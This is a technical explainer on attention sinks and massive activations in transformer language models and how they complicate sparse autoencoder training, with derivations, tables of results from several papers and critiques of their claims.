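# Attention-sink activations in language models and their effect on training sparse autoencoders

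## The residual stream, attention sinks and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set, and researchers hope that many of these directions stand for something a person can name, such as a topic or a programming language. Attention-sink activations are the vectors that a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, computes for a few tokens (words or pieces of words) that draw a large share of attention whatever the text is about. The first token of a sequence is nearly always one of these tokens. In most current models, attention-sink activations are also far longer vectors than any others. This complicates SAE training, which minimises squared error, because that error grows with the square of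 a vector's length and a few sink activations can therefore account for much of the total.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, measured the activations at a middle layer of Meta's 2023 model LLaMA2-7B, where each token has a vector of 4,096 coordinates. The median coordinate had a magnitude of 0.2, and the two largest had magnitudes of 2,622 and 1,547. If both belong to the first token, as the paper's account of where such values occur suggests, that token's vector has a length of about √(2622² + 1547²) ≈ 3,040. An ordinary token's vector, with typical coordinates around 0.2, has a length of roughly 20 to 25, so the first token's vector would be more than a hundred times as long.

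Suppose an ordinary activation has length 1 and the first token's activation has length 100. An SAE that outputs zero for the ordinary activation has a squared error of 1, the same as if it reconstructed the first token's activation with an error of 1% of its length.

### The residual stream and RMSNorm

A transformer keeps one vector for each token, the residual stream. The vector starts as an embedding looked up for that token, and then every layer adds to it twice, once from an attention block and once from a feed-forward block. In the notation of Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, block *i* performs

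$$x_{i+1} = x_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x_i)).$$

For an attention block, F also takes the vectors of earlier tokens as input. In work on SAEs, an activation is the vector at one token and one place in the model, usually the residual stream after some layer. Its norm, written ‖x‖, is its Euclidean length.

RMSNorm rescales the vector before a block receives it:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|} \odot g,$$

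where *d* is the number of coordinates and *g* is a learned gain for each coordinate. Divide by ‖x‖ and the length is gone. Two activations that point the same way produce the same block input even if one is a hundred times longer. An SAE on the residual stream takes its input one step earlier, before the rescaling, and so it has to reproduce a length that the next block never receives.

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, compared the effects of activation direction and norm in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They took random pairs of tokens and swapped either the directions or the norms of their activations. Swapping directions changed the model's output distribution 219 times as much as swapping norms, measured by KL divergence. Random pairs contain few sink tokens, though, so the figure mostly describes ordinary ones. A sink's large norm still matters across blocks,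 even though normalisation removes it from each block's input, because later blocks add vectors of ordinary size that barely change the sink's direction.

### Why a head attends to a token it does not need

An attention block contains many heads. Each head computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v* for every token, all of them linear functions of the normalised vectors. For token *i* it scores the query against the keys of all tokens up to *i*, converts the scores to weights with the softmax function, and outputs a weighted sum of values:

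$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j,$$

with *d_h* the width of the head. The weights are positive and sum to one, so no choice of scores lets a head attend to nothing.

Suppose an attention head matches closing brackets to opening ones, and the text so far has 100 tokens and no brackets. If all the scores are 0, every token gets a weight of 0.01 and the head adds the average of 100 irrelevant values to the residual stream. If the first token scores 8 instead, its weight rises to about 97%. When that token's value vector is also close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) lists this "no-op" reading among the influential interpretations of attention sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found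 that the first token of LLaMA3-8B does have much smaller keys and values than other tokens, although its norm in the residual stream is much larger.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues introduced the name "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They wanted to run models on endless text while storing keys and values for only the most recent tokens, but the models broke down as soon as the first tokens were dropped. For Llama-2-13B, the perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) was 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens alone and 5.40 with the first four plus the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position matters much more than their content. The paper's explanation is that every later token can attend to the first one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues reached a similar result across seven Llama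 and Qwen models, where over 98% of the vocabulary developed extreme values when placed first.

Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, which computes each weight on its own without normalisation, and found no sinks in models of up to one billion parameters. This is fairly direct evidence that the sum-to-one constraint causes sinks. But Xiao and colleagues had also trained a 160-million-parameter model with a 1 added to the softmax denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than one, and it still performed better with more initial tokens in the key-value cache (perplexity 19.90 with one, 18.01 with four). Gu and colleagues say that sinks stem "at least partially" from normalisation, and these experiments don't seem to support a stronger claim.

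### Attention sink, massive activation, sink activation

An attention sink is a pattern in the weights *a_ij* in which a few tokens receive a large share of attention regardless of their relevance. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, gives a common test, in which token *j* counts as a sink if the total attention it receives from all tokens exceeds τ times the average total. Since each token's attention weights sum to one, the average total is exactly 1, and a token in a sequence of length L can receive at most L. With the survey's example value of τ = 1,000, only sequences of more than 1,000 tokens can contain a sink. The survey also excludes tokens that receive heavy attention because they carry useful information.

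A massive activation is a single number. Sun, Chen and colleagues coined the term in 2024 for a coordinate of the residual stream whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. Such values occur in a few fixed coordinates, numbers 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B, and there only on the first token and the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur on the first token only, and in Mixtral-8x7B also on some words like "and" and "of". (The vocabulary is unfortunate. In that paper "activation" means one scalar, while in work on SAEs it means the whole vector.)

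A sink activation is the whole residual-stream vector of a sink token, and an SAE takes this whole vector as input. In most current models, early blocks add massive activations to the vector, which make its norm very large.

The distinction matters because the three don't always occur together. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with seven billion parameters from scratch and varied the placement of normalisation. The "sink ratio" below, a measure taken from Gu and colleagues, reflects how many attention heads concentrate on a sink.

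| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| On queries and keys, and after each block | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |

In the last model the attention sinks are nearly as strong as in the first, but the extreme values have almost disappeared. The LessWrong post *the curious case of the bos token* reports a similar result from a smaller experiment. It used a GPT-2 variant with a separate learned vector inserted after each feed-forward block at the position of the BOS token, a special marker that some models place before the text. Values at that position stayed between −3 and 3, and the token still drew substantial attention. The post also reports that in the ordinary GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, values at later positions are typically two orders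 of magnitude smaller than those at the BOS token. So a model can have attention sinks without sink activations of unusual length, though most widely used models have both.

### The sparse autoencoder

The case for SAEs rests on superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If an activation is a sum of a few such directions, a network trained to find sparse sums might recover them. An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

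$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

Each entry of *f* is a latent. Its row of the encoder matrix helps determine how strongly it responds to an activation, and its column of the decoder matrix is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The set of decoder directions is the dictionary, and its size is usually several times *d*. The decoder bias *b_dec* is a constant vector added to every reconstruction. Some versions don't subtract it from the input. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖², and σ or an extra penalty keeps most latents at zero.

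Most recipes fix every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise, if an SAE has a penalty on the size of its latents, training could reduce the penalty without changing the output by halving a latent and doubling its decoder direction. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to remove the part of the gradient that would change the direction's length and rescale the direction to length 1 at each step. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead prevented this by multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

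*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) compares the four sparsity rules in common use. Here, *z* denotes the encoder's output before sparsification.

- L1 penalty: σ is a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and the loss gains a term λ Σ|f_i|.
- TopK: keep the *k* largest entries of *z* for each token and set the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK: keep the *n* × *k* largest entries across a batch of *n* tokens, so that one token may use many latents and another almost none. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.
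- JumpReLU: keep z_i only if it exceeds a threshold θ_i learned for that latent, with a penalty on the number of active latents.

A two-dimensional example shows how a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an input. The three decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The encoder rows equal the decoder directions, all biases are zero, and TopK uses *k* = 1. For x = (2, 4), the encoder gives 2, 4 and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. TopK keeps only the third latent, so the reconstruction is 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52). The error is (−0.64, 0.48), and its squared length is 0.64.

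An L1 penalty would reduce the value of that latent. With only the third latent active and λ = 1, the loss as a function of its value *f* is 0.64 + (4.4 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = 3.9, whereas reconstruction is best at f = 4.4. This reduction is the main complaint against L1 and a reason for the other rules.

If the input in the earlier TopK example is made a hundred times longer, x = (200, 400), TopK still selects the same latent, now with an activation of 440. The reconstruction is just as good in relative terms, but the squared error is 6,400. RMSNorm with a gain of 1 maps both the original and the longer input to (0.63, 1.26).

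### Measuring and using a dictionary

L0 is the number of latents active on a token, and authors usually report the average. The average can hide a wide spread: Bussmann and colleagues found tokens with one active latent and others with more than 80, and activations at the BOS token formed a peak at the low end. The fraction of variance explained is

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)},$$

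where Var(x) is the mean squared distance of the activations from their average. An SAE that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. A dead latent never, or almost never, activates, and takes up room in the dictionary for nothing. Templeton and colleagues, who trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, counted a latent as dead if it stayed silent over ten million tokens. With fewer than 300 latents active per token, their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, but the dead share rose from about 2% in a dictionary of one million latents to 65% in one of 34 million. TopK and BatchTopK recipes add an auxiliary loss against this, which trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever error remains.

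People mostly want a dictionary for its individual latents. They first name each latent by reading the passages where it is most active, or by having a language model do so. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. They also used latents to steer the model, since setting a latent to a chosen value while the model runs changes the output in line with the latent's name. In sparse probing, a classifier uses only the few latents that best predict a labelled concept. With one latent from Naihin and Stambler's standard BatchTopK SAE, classifiers averaged 0.667 accuracy over eight datasets. Other researchers trace circuits by working out which latents influence which later ones as the model produces an answer.

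Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) survey these uses cautiously in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A latent can match its description well without the network using it for anything, so a good match is, on its own, weak evidence that the network uses the latent. SAEs whose directions have barely moved from their random starting points also score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

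Some latents have names that refer to the sink. For example, Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, lists one from Gemma-2B's residual stream that was automatically labelled as the beginning of a text, with the BOS token given as an example.

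## How sink tokens acquire very large norms

The first token of a sequence starts with a vector of ordinary norm. In LLaMA2-7B, the norm stays roughly the same through the first layer, but by the end of the second it is more than a hundred times that of neighbouring tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama and Qwen models, one or two early feed-forward blocks produce nearly all of this increase, the residual stream carries it through the middle of the network, and a few late blocks remove it.

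### Rise, plateau and fall

LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The massive activations first appear at the second layer's feed-forward block (block 4 of 64). Sun, Chen and colleagues measured the two largest coordinates across 100 long sequences and found means of 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of only 141 and 83.

Each block adds its output to the residual stream without overwriting anything, so these values stay until a block cancels them. The blocks in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, roughly 3 to 30 compared with 2,557. Block 62 then adds values of about the same size as the original ones but with the opposite sign, which returns the coordinates to the ordinary range.

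Other models follow the same course, with the blocks in different places. Even numbers below are feed-forward blocks and odd numbers are attention blocks.

| Model | Blocks | Rise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

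Whether an SAE's training data includes massive activations depends on the layer it is trained on. In Qwen3 8B they appear at layer 7 of 36, so the data for an SAE includes them at layer 20 but not at layer 5.

A likely reason for the late cancellation is that the model normalises the stream once more before predicting the next token. If the massive activations were still there, they would dominate the normalised vector, and the prediction after the first token would hardly depend on what that token was. However, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that massive activations reappear on the first token in the last two layers of the models they studied, and they offer no explanation.

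### The feed-forward block as an amplifier

The feed-forward block in these models is a SwiGLU, which multiplies two linear readings of its input together, after passing one of them through a smooth gate:

$$F(h) = W_{down}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}h) \odot W_{up}h\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here *h* is the output of RMSNorm. Its learned gain can be folded into the matrices that follow, so *h* has length exactly √d.

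For large positive *z*, SiLU(z) is close to *z*. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that in LLaMA2-7B the gate operates close to this regime on tokens that develop massive activations. Replace SiLU(z) by *z*, write *w_i* and *u_i* for the *i*-th rows of the gate and up matrices, and write *D_ki* for the entries of the down matrix. Coordinate *k* of the output becomes

$$F_k(h) \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(w_i \cdot h)(u_i \cdot h) = h^\top U_k h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\, w_i u_i^\top.$$

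Only the symmetric part of *U_k*, S_k = ½(U_k + U_kᵀ), affects the result. For most coordinates its eigenvalues are unremarkable. For the coordinates that hold massive activations, a single eigenvalue λ_k is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Let *s* be the corresponding eigenvector, of length 1, and θ the angle between *s* and *h*. Then

$$F_k(h) \approx \lambda_k (s \cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k \|h\|^2 \cos^2\theta = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta.$$

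The last line of the paper's derivation is λ√d·cos θ, which doesn't follow from the squared projection in the line above it and looks like a slip. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector in a random direction has an average cos²θ of 1/4,096, so using the squared projection, the block outputs about λ. The output rises to 1,024λ at cos θ = 0.5 and 4,096λ at perfect alignment, where the printed formula would give only 64λ.

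The large eigenvalue comes from a few hidden units that have unusually large entries in the down matrix for these coordinates and whose gate and up rows are nearly parallel. Suppose there is just one such unit, with gate row w = a·s and up row u = b·s. It contributes D_k·a·b·(s·h)² to coordinate *k*. The factor (s·h)² is the same for every coordinate, so the massive activations rise together, and the ratio between any two of them depends only on the down matrix. This partly explains why sink activations share one direction.

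(The formula holds on one side only. It would give the same output for *h* and −*h*, but if *h* makes the gate's input large and positive, −*h* makes it large and negative, and SiLU then returns almost zero.)

SwiGLU blocks produce massive activations efficiently, but they aren't necessary for them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7B models with other feed-forward designs. With a standard two-layer GeLU block, the largest value was 3,369, close to the SwiGLU baseline's 3,818. It was 688 with a single linear layer and 637 in a model with only attention blocks, and in both of these models the values built up gradually over many layers. All of the models had attention sinks.

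### Why the first token, and sometimes a full stop

The amplifier is available to every token, and only a few set it off. What singles out the first token is that it has nothing before it to attend to. Its attention weight on itself is always 1, so the softmax drops out and the attention block reduces to

$$\mathrm{Attn}(h) = \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O W_V\, h,$$

a fixed linear map that is the same in every prompt. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this map turns the first token's vector towards *s*. Later tokens mix in the values of other tokens, and their projection onto *s* is usually negligible.

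The first token's activations at every layer therefore depend only on which token it is. In a model that always starts with a BOS token, the sink activation at a given layer is the same vector in every sequence, apart from rounding.

Almost any token develops massive activations when it comes first. In the vocabulary probe by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 98.4% of items did so in the two Qwen2.5 models, 99.65% in the two Llama 2 models, 99.77% in Llama 3 8B and 99.93% in the two Qwen3 models. The same items rarely developed them at later positions. Most of the items that did not develop them in first position were rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values.

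However, linearity alone can't explain why some 32,000 embeddings all end up near *s*, because a linear map sends different vectors to different places. The embeddings would need to share a component that the map picks out. The exceptions fit this idea, since an untrained embedding would lack such a component, but the vocabulary probe doesn't show how the embeddings end up near *s*, only that they do.

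Sinks form in other ways in other architectures. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) studies models that add a learned position vector to each token. In these models, the sink arises from a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward block's transformation of the position vector, and structure in the key matrix. Architectures that lack any one of these components still form sinks.

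Full stops and line breaks sometimes behave like the first token. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the learned gain of RMSNorm, so they are unusually large after normalisation, and many early heads then attend from such a token mostly to itself. When its attention weight on itself is close to 1, the token goes through almost the same fixed map as a first token and can also end up aligned with *s*.

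Which tokens have massive activations depends on the model. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them only on the first token in LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, as in Mixtral, they also appear on several delimiters and semantically weak words, and in LLaMA2-70B even on the "2" in some dates. Their explanation is that overwriting a token's vector with a constant erases information about that token, and a comma carries little information. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why LLaMA2-13B has massive activations on only one token and LLaMA2-70B on many.

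### The dispute over the trigger

Three papers from 2026 agree that an early feed-forward block produces the massive activations, but disagree about what in its input triggers them. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the assumption that SiLU behaves like the identity function. They compared the gate's input and output on first tokens in six models. If SiLU did behave like the identity, the cosine similarity and length ratio of the two vectors would both be close to 1. They were 0.97 and 0.81 in LLaMA-2-7B, but only 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.30 and 0.12 in QwQ-32B.

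One proposed cause of the massive activations is a large positive or negative value at a single coordinate of the block's input, which is coordinate 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 there, and all its other coordinates were below 2 in magnitude. The four later tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 at coordinate 894. In a test of this explanation, the block received random vectors whose largest value had been moved to a chosen coordinate. The output contained massive activations when that value was at coordinate 894, but not when it was at coordinate 0 or 1742. Each of the other five models has its own such coordinate, and in three of them the value must be strongly negative.

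The mathematics behind this is quite close to the quadratic account. Let the input be *x* times the unit vector of coordinate *i*, plus a fixed remainder. As *x* grows, SiLU passes each hidden unit *j* whose gate weight on that coordinate is positive and shuts off the others, so the output approaches

$$x^2 \sum_{j:\, W_{gate}^{(j,i)} > 0} W_{gate}^{(j,i)}\, W_{up}^{(j,i)}\, W_{down}^{(:,j)}.$$

In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a single column of the down matrix accounts for 99.98% of the squared weight in this sum, and that column has the same shape as the massive activations. In the other models, two or three columns with similar shapes play this role together.

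This is again a quadratic amplifier, whose trigger direction *s* lies along one coordinate axis. The SiLU measurements weaken the earlier account less than they seem to, because they average over all hidden units, while the output depends on a few units with very large down-projection weights. The quadratic formula can hold if the gates of those few units are open, even where most of the others are closed. Mao and colleagues add that the trigger direction is often close to a single axis, and that only one sign of it triggers the amplification.

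Their claim that the coordinate "controls" the massive activations needs some care as well. They overwrote coordinate 894 of the first token in ten sentences and measured the average share of attention that the token received in the next layer. Unmodified, the share was 0.89. It stayed near 0.89 for every value down to −2.5, which includes the values that ordinary tokens have. Only below about −7.5 did the massive activations disappear and the share drop to 0.46. So a strongly negative value is enough to shut the amplifier, but the sink survives when the coordinate is merely ordinary, and something else in the first token's vector must be helping. (Some of the remaining 0.46 is a matter of counting. Early tokens have few others to attend to, and in a ten-token sentence perfectly even attention would already give the first token 0.29.)

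Shi, Wang and colleagues emphasise the role of RMSNorm. In Qwen3-4B, massive activations emerge at layer 7. The RMSNorm in that layer's feed-forward block also gives the first token a much larger output than other tokens, because the first token's vector is concentrated in the coordinates with the largest learned gains. When they removed this normalisation, massive activations still formed but were much smaller. When they removed the feed-forward block instead, large values still emerged in the middle layers and then faded with depth. The second result fits poorly with the paper's title, because it means other layers can produce large values too. Qwen2.5 7B, which has two blocks in the "rise" column above, also doesn't fit a single-layer explanation.

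The role of the gain is compatible with both other accounts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold it into the weight matrices, where it helps determine *s*, and a large gain on one coordinate would produce the kind of lone outlier that Mao and colleagues describe. The accounts conflict, however, on where the large norms emerge. Shi, Wang and colleagues place the emergence at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, while Mao and colleagues place it in the second layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. The two groups may define emergence differently, because the first token's norm in Llama 3.1 keeps growing after layer 6.

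### Sinks without large norms

Training experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues are evidence against the conclusion of Shi, Wang and colleagues that massive activations, not softmax, cause attention sinks. The experiments measured the sink ratio, which is the fraction of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average. The baseline, with normalisation before each block (pre-norm), had a sink ratio of 46.0% and a largest value of 3,818. A second RMSNorm after each block limits how much the block can add to the stream, which explains why the largest value fell so far in the models compared earlier while the sink ratio barely changed.

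DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately and never rescales the whole vector, so a massive activation can't shrink the other coordinates as it does under RMSNorm. In a model with DynamicTanh, the largest activation was only 153, but the sink ratio rose to 61.0%. Perplexity was 10.0, compared with 10.1 for the baseline. The first token still served as the sink, by some means that doesn't depend on its norm, so a norm filter would find little in such a model.

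Some ordinary training choices also move the largest activation value and the sink ratio in opposite directions. Removing weight decay raised the largest value to 12,275 and lowered the sink ratio to 33.8%. Training on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion halved the largest value to 1,848 and raised the sink ratio to 63.3%. Narrowing each head from 128 dimensions to 8 reduced both, the largest value to 291 and the sink ratio to 4.1%, but raised perplexity to 11.3. The proposed explanation is that a narrow head has too few dimensions to keep the sink's key separate from all the others.

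### Gated attention

There is one change to the architecture that removes both. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the output of each attention head by a gate before it reaches the residual stream. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the gate for head *h* as

$$g_h(x) = \sigma(x W^g_h),$$

where *x* is the normalised vector of the current token and σ is the sigmoid, which returns values between 0 and 1. The attention weights still sum to one. But a head that finds nothing relevant can now close its gate and add almost nothing, and it no longer needs a token with a tiny value vector for that purpose.

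Qiu and colleagues trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on 3.5 trillion tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) summarises their ablation on a 15-billion-parameter model. A separate gate for each head reduced the attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. A single gate value shared by all heads also reduced activations, but the first token still received 30.1% of the attention.

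Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same pattern in their 7B models and varied what the gate could depend on:

| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Per coordinate, from the current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Per head, from the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One for all heads, from the current vector | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
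| Per head, constant | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| From the position only | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| From the token's embedding only | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

A gate removes sinks only if its value depends on the current context and is computed separately for each head. A constant gate applied in almost as many places barely reduces sinks, so the extra multiplication is unlikely to be the cause.

Qiu and colleagues name Qwen3-Next as a released model family that uses their gate, and they have also published their own research models. Wang (2026) says in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* that production models have adopted the design, but doesn't name any. OpenAI's gpt-oss models instead address the problem with an extra learned term in each head's softmax. These designs don't help with the Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models discussed above, which all have massive activations. Adding gates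 to an already trained model doesn't seem to work well. When Shi, Wang and colleagues added gated attention to Qwen3-4B during fine-tuning, its accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, was 74.3%, compared with 80.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

### What the sinks are for

A trained model depends heavily on its massive activations, though not on any information in them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the four massive activations in the output of LLaMA2-7B's second layer, perplexity on WikiText went from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the four activations to their average values instead left perplexity and accuracy unchanged, as did zeroing four median-sized activations. The researchers conclude that massive activations act as constant bias terms. In support of this, models they trained with explicit bias vectors among the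 keys and values did not develop massive activations.

That leaves open what the bias is for. The most common answer is the no-op, which Wang calls abstention. To isolate it, Wang trained models of 10 to 350 million parameters in which each head has a learned number *b* in its softmax denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})}.$$

This is the gpt-oss design, and it amounts to an extra token whose value vector is zero. In the 350-million-parameter model, attention on the first token fell from 11% to 0.7%, and 53% of all attention went to the extra term. The first token's value vector, which was 0.36 times as long as later ones in the baseline, returned to a normal length. But when Wang gated the value vectors on their own content and not on the query, a sink remained on the first token. The sink therefore disappears when a head gets another way to abstain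 on a particular query, but not when it gets some other kind of gate. Together with the gating results at 7 and 15 billion parameters, this is good evidence for the no-op account.

Wang also credits Barbero and colleagues (2025) with the view that abstention prevents over-mixing. Every attention layer averages information across tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors could become too alike to be useful. Wang cites a proof by Súkeník and colleagues (2026) that a sink pattern is equivalent to a zero output. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) goes further and claims that softmax models must form sinks on tasks where the right behaviour depends on a trigger. Wang's experiments show that heads abstain when given a way to, but they don't show what would go wrong if heads couldn't, because the baseline already abstains through its sink. This may be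 why adding a built-in way to abstain improved the loss so little, by 0.0185 nats at 10 million parameters and 0.0052 at 124 million. At 350 million, the three training runs gave 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026, which vary too much to support a firm conclusion.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose more specifically that the purpose of sinks is to bias attention towards short range. They observed that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens, so the sink would absorb attention that distant tokens might get. When they computed the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, leaving out predictions from short contexts, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0%. With positions 2,048 to 4,096, it fell to 1.2%. I think this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the paper always measures the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and these models were never trained to predict anything at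 positions that early. Their heads might still form sinks at position 3,000. Massive activations also remained in the model with loss at positions 1,024 to 4,096, where the largest value was 38,470, ten times the baseline.

The same paper also argues that the pairing of sinks and massive activations is an architectural by-product, because either one can be suppressed with hardly any change in perplexity. This is compatible with the no-op account. Heads need some way to abstain, and pre-norm models happen to provide one through a very long vector on the first token. The collapse that Sun, Chen and colleagues saw doesn't count against the by-product claim, because the model had already been trained to rely on the constant.

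Shi, Wang and colleagues illustrated the difference by zeroing the first token's entire input to attention in Qwen3-4B from layer 7 onwards. Average accuracy on five benchmarks dropped from 64.4% to 37.9%, but fine-tuning the model with the zeros in place raised it to 62.2%. A zero input gives a zero key and a zero value, so the heads could still attend to the token without it contributing anything. Fine-tuning made up for most of the effect of losing the input's length and direction.

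## Why sink activations share one direction

The amplifier in the early feed-forward block writes to the same few coordinates every time, and in nearly the same proportions. After that block, a sink activation is the sum of a long fixed part and a short variable one:

$$h = c\,u + e.$$

Here *u* is a unit vector with only a few non-zero coordinates, and *c* is a large number that may differ between sink tokens. The remainder *e* includes the token's own embedding and whatever the other blocks have added. For the first token of LLaMA2-7B, the non-zero coordinates of *u* are 1415 and 2533, and *c* is about 3,000.

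### The fixed part and the remainder

Suppose two sink tokens have the same *c*, and their remainders are at right angles to *u* and to each other, each with length εc. The dot product of the two activations is c², and each has a squared length of c²(1 + ε²), so

$$\cos(h_1, h_2) = \frac{c^2}{c^2(1+\varepsilon^2)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon^2}.$$

For ε = 0.05, the cosine similarity is 1/1.0025, or about 0.998, so the activations are only about 4 degrees apart even though their remainders are orthogonal.

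RMSNorm (leaving out its gain) turns such an activation into

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{u + e/c}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}.$$

After normalisation, an ordinary token's content has length √d. A sink's remainder *e* has length of only about 0.05√d, so the next block receives almost the same vector from every sink. In the residual stream itself, *e* keeps its full size.

The values that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured in LLaMA2-7B fit this form well. The four largest in one hidden state were 2,622 and 1,547, presumably both on the first token, and 802 and 477, presumably both on a full stop or line break. If so, the ratios within the two pairs are 1.69 and 1.68. One sink activation is more than three times as long as the other, but within these two coordinates their directions differ by about 0.2 degrees. The fifth-largest value was 157, about 5% of the first token's *c*.

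The two coordinates vary from one text to another by about the same percentage of their means, 5.5% in LLaMA2-7B and about 1% in LLaMA2-13B. One would expect this if *c* varies slightly and *u* stays fixed, but two coordinates varying independently could also produce equal percentages.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed the collapse by comparing the sink tokens of LLaMA2-7B before and after the amplifying block. The vectors varied from token to token before the block, but their cosine similarities approached 1.0 after it. Shi, Wang and colleagues fed texts from several tasks into Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token, and found that the first token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction in all of them from layer 7 onwards. Its norm was also stable through the middle layers.

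These similarities are high partly because any two vectors that share two enormous coordinates in the same ratio have a cosine close to 1, whatever their other 4,094 coordinates contain. The collapse therefore shows only that information about the token is now a tiny share of the vector, not that the model has erased it.

The direction is less constant from layer to layer. *OrthoRank* (Shin, Oh and Oh, 2025) compared the first token's normalised vectors at different depths. In Mistral-7B, the cosines between layers after the sink formed were all close to 1. In LLaMA2-13B, the layers fell into groups, with cosines close to 1 within a group and nearer 0.8 between groups. Some of that gap may come from RMSNorm, because each layer has its own gain, which can change the ratio between the two large coordinates.

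### Three meanings of "isolated"

Calling sink activations "isolated" can mean that they cluster tightly together, that they lie at a wide angle to the activations of ordinary tokens, or that they lie in directions to which the model's output layer gives little weight. The evidence for each claim comes from a different set of models.

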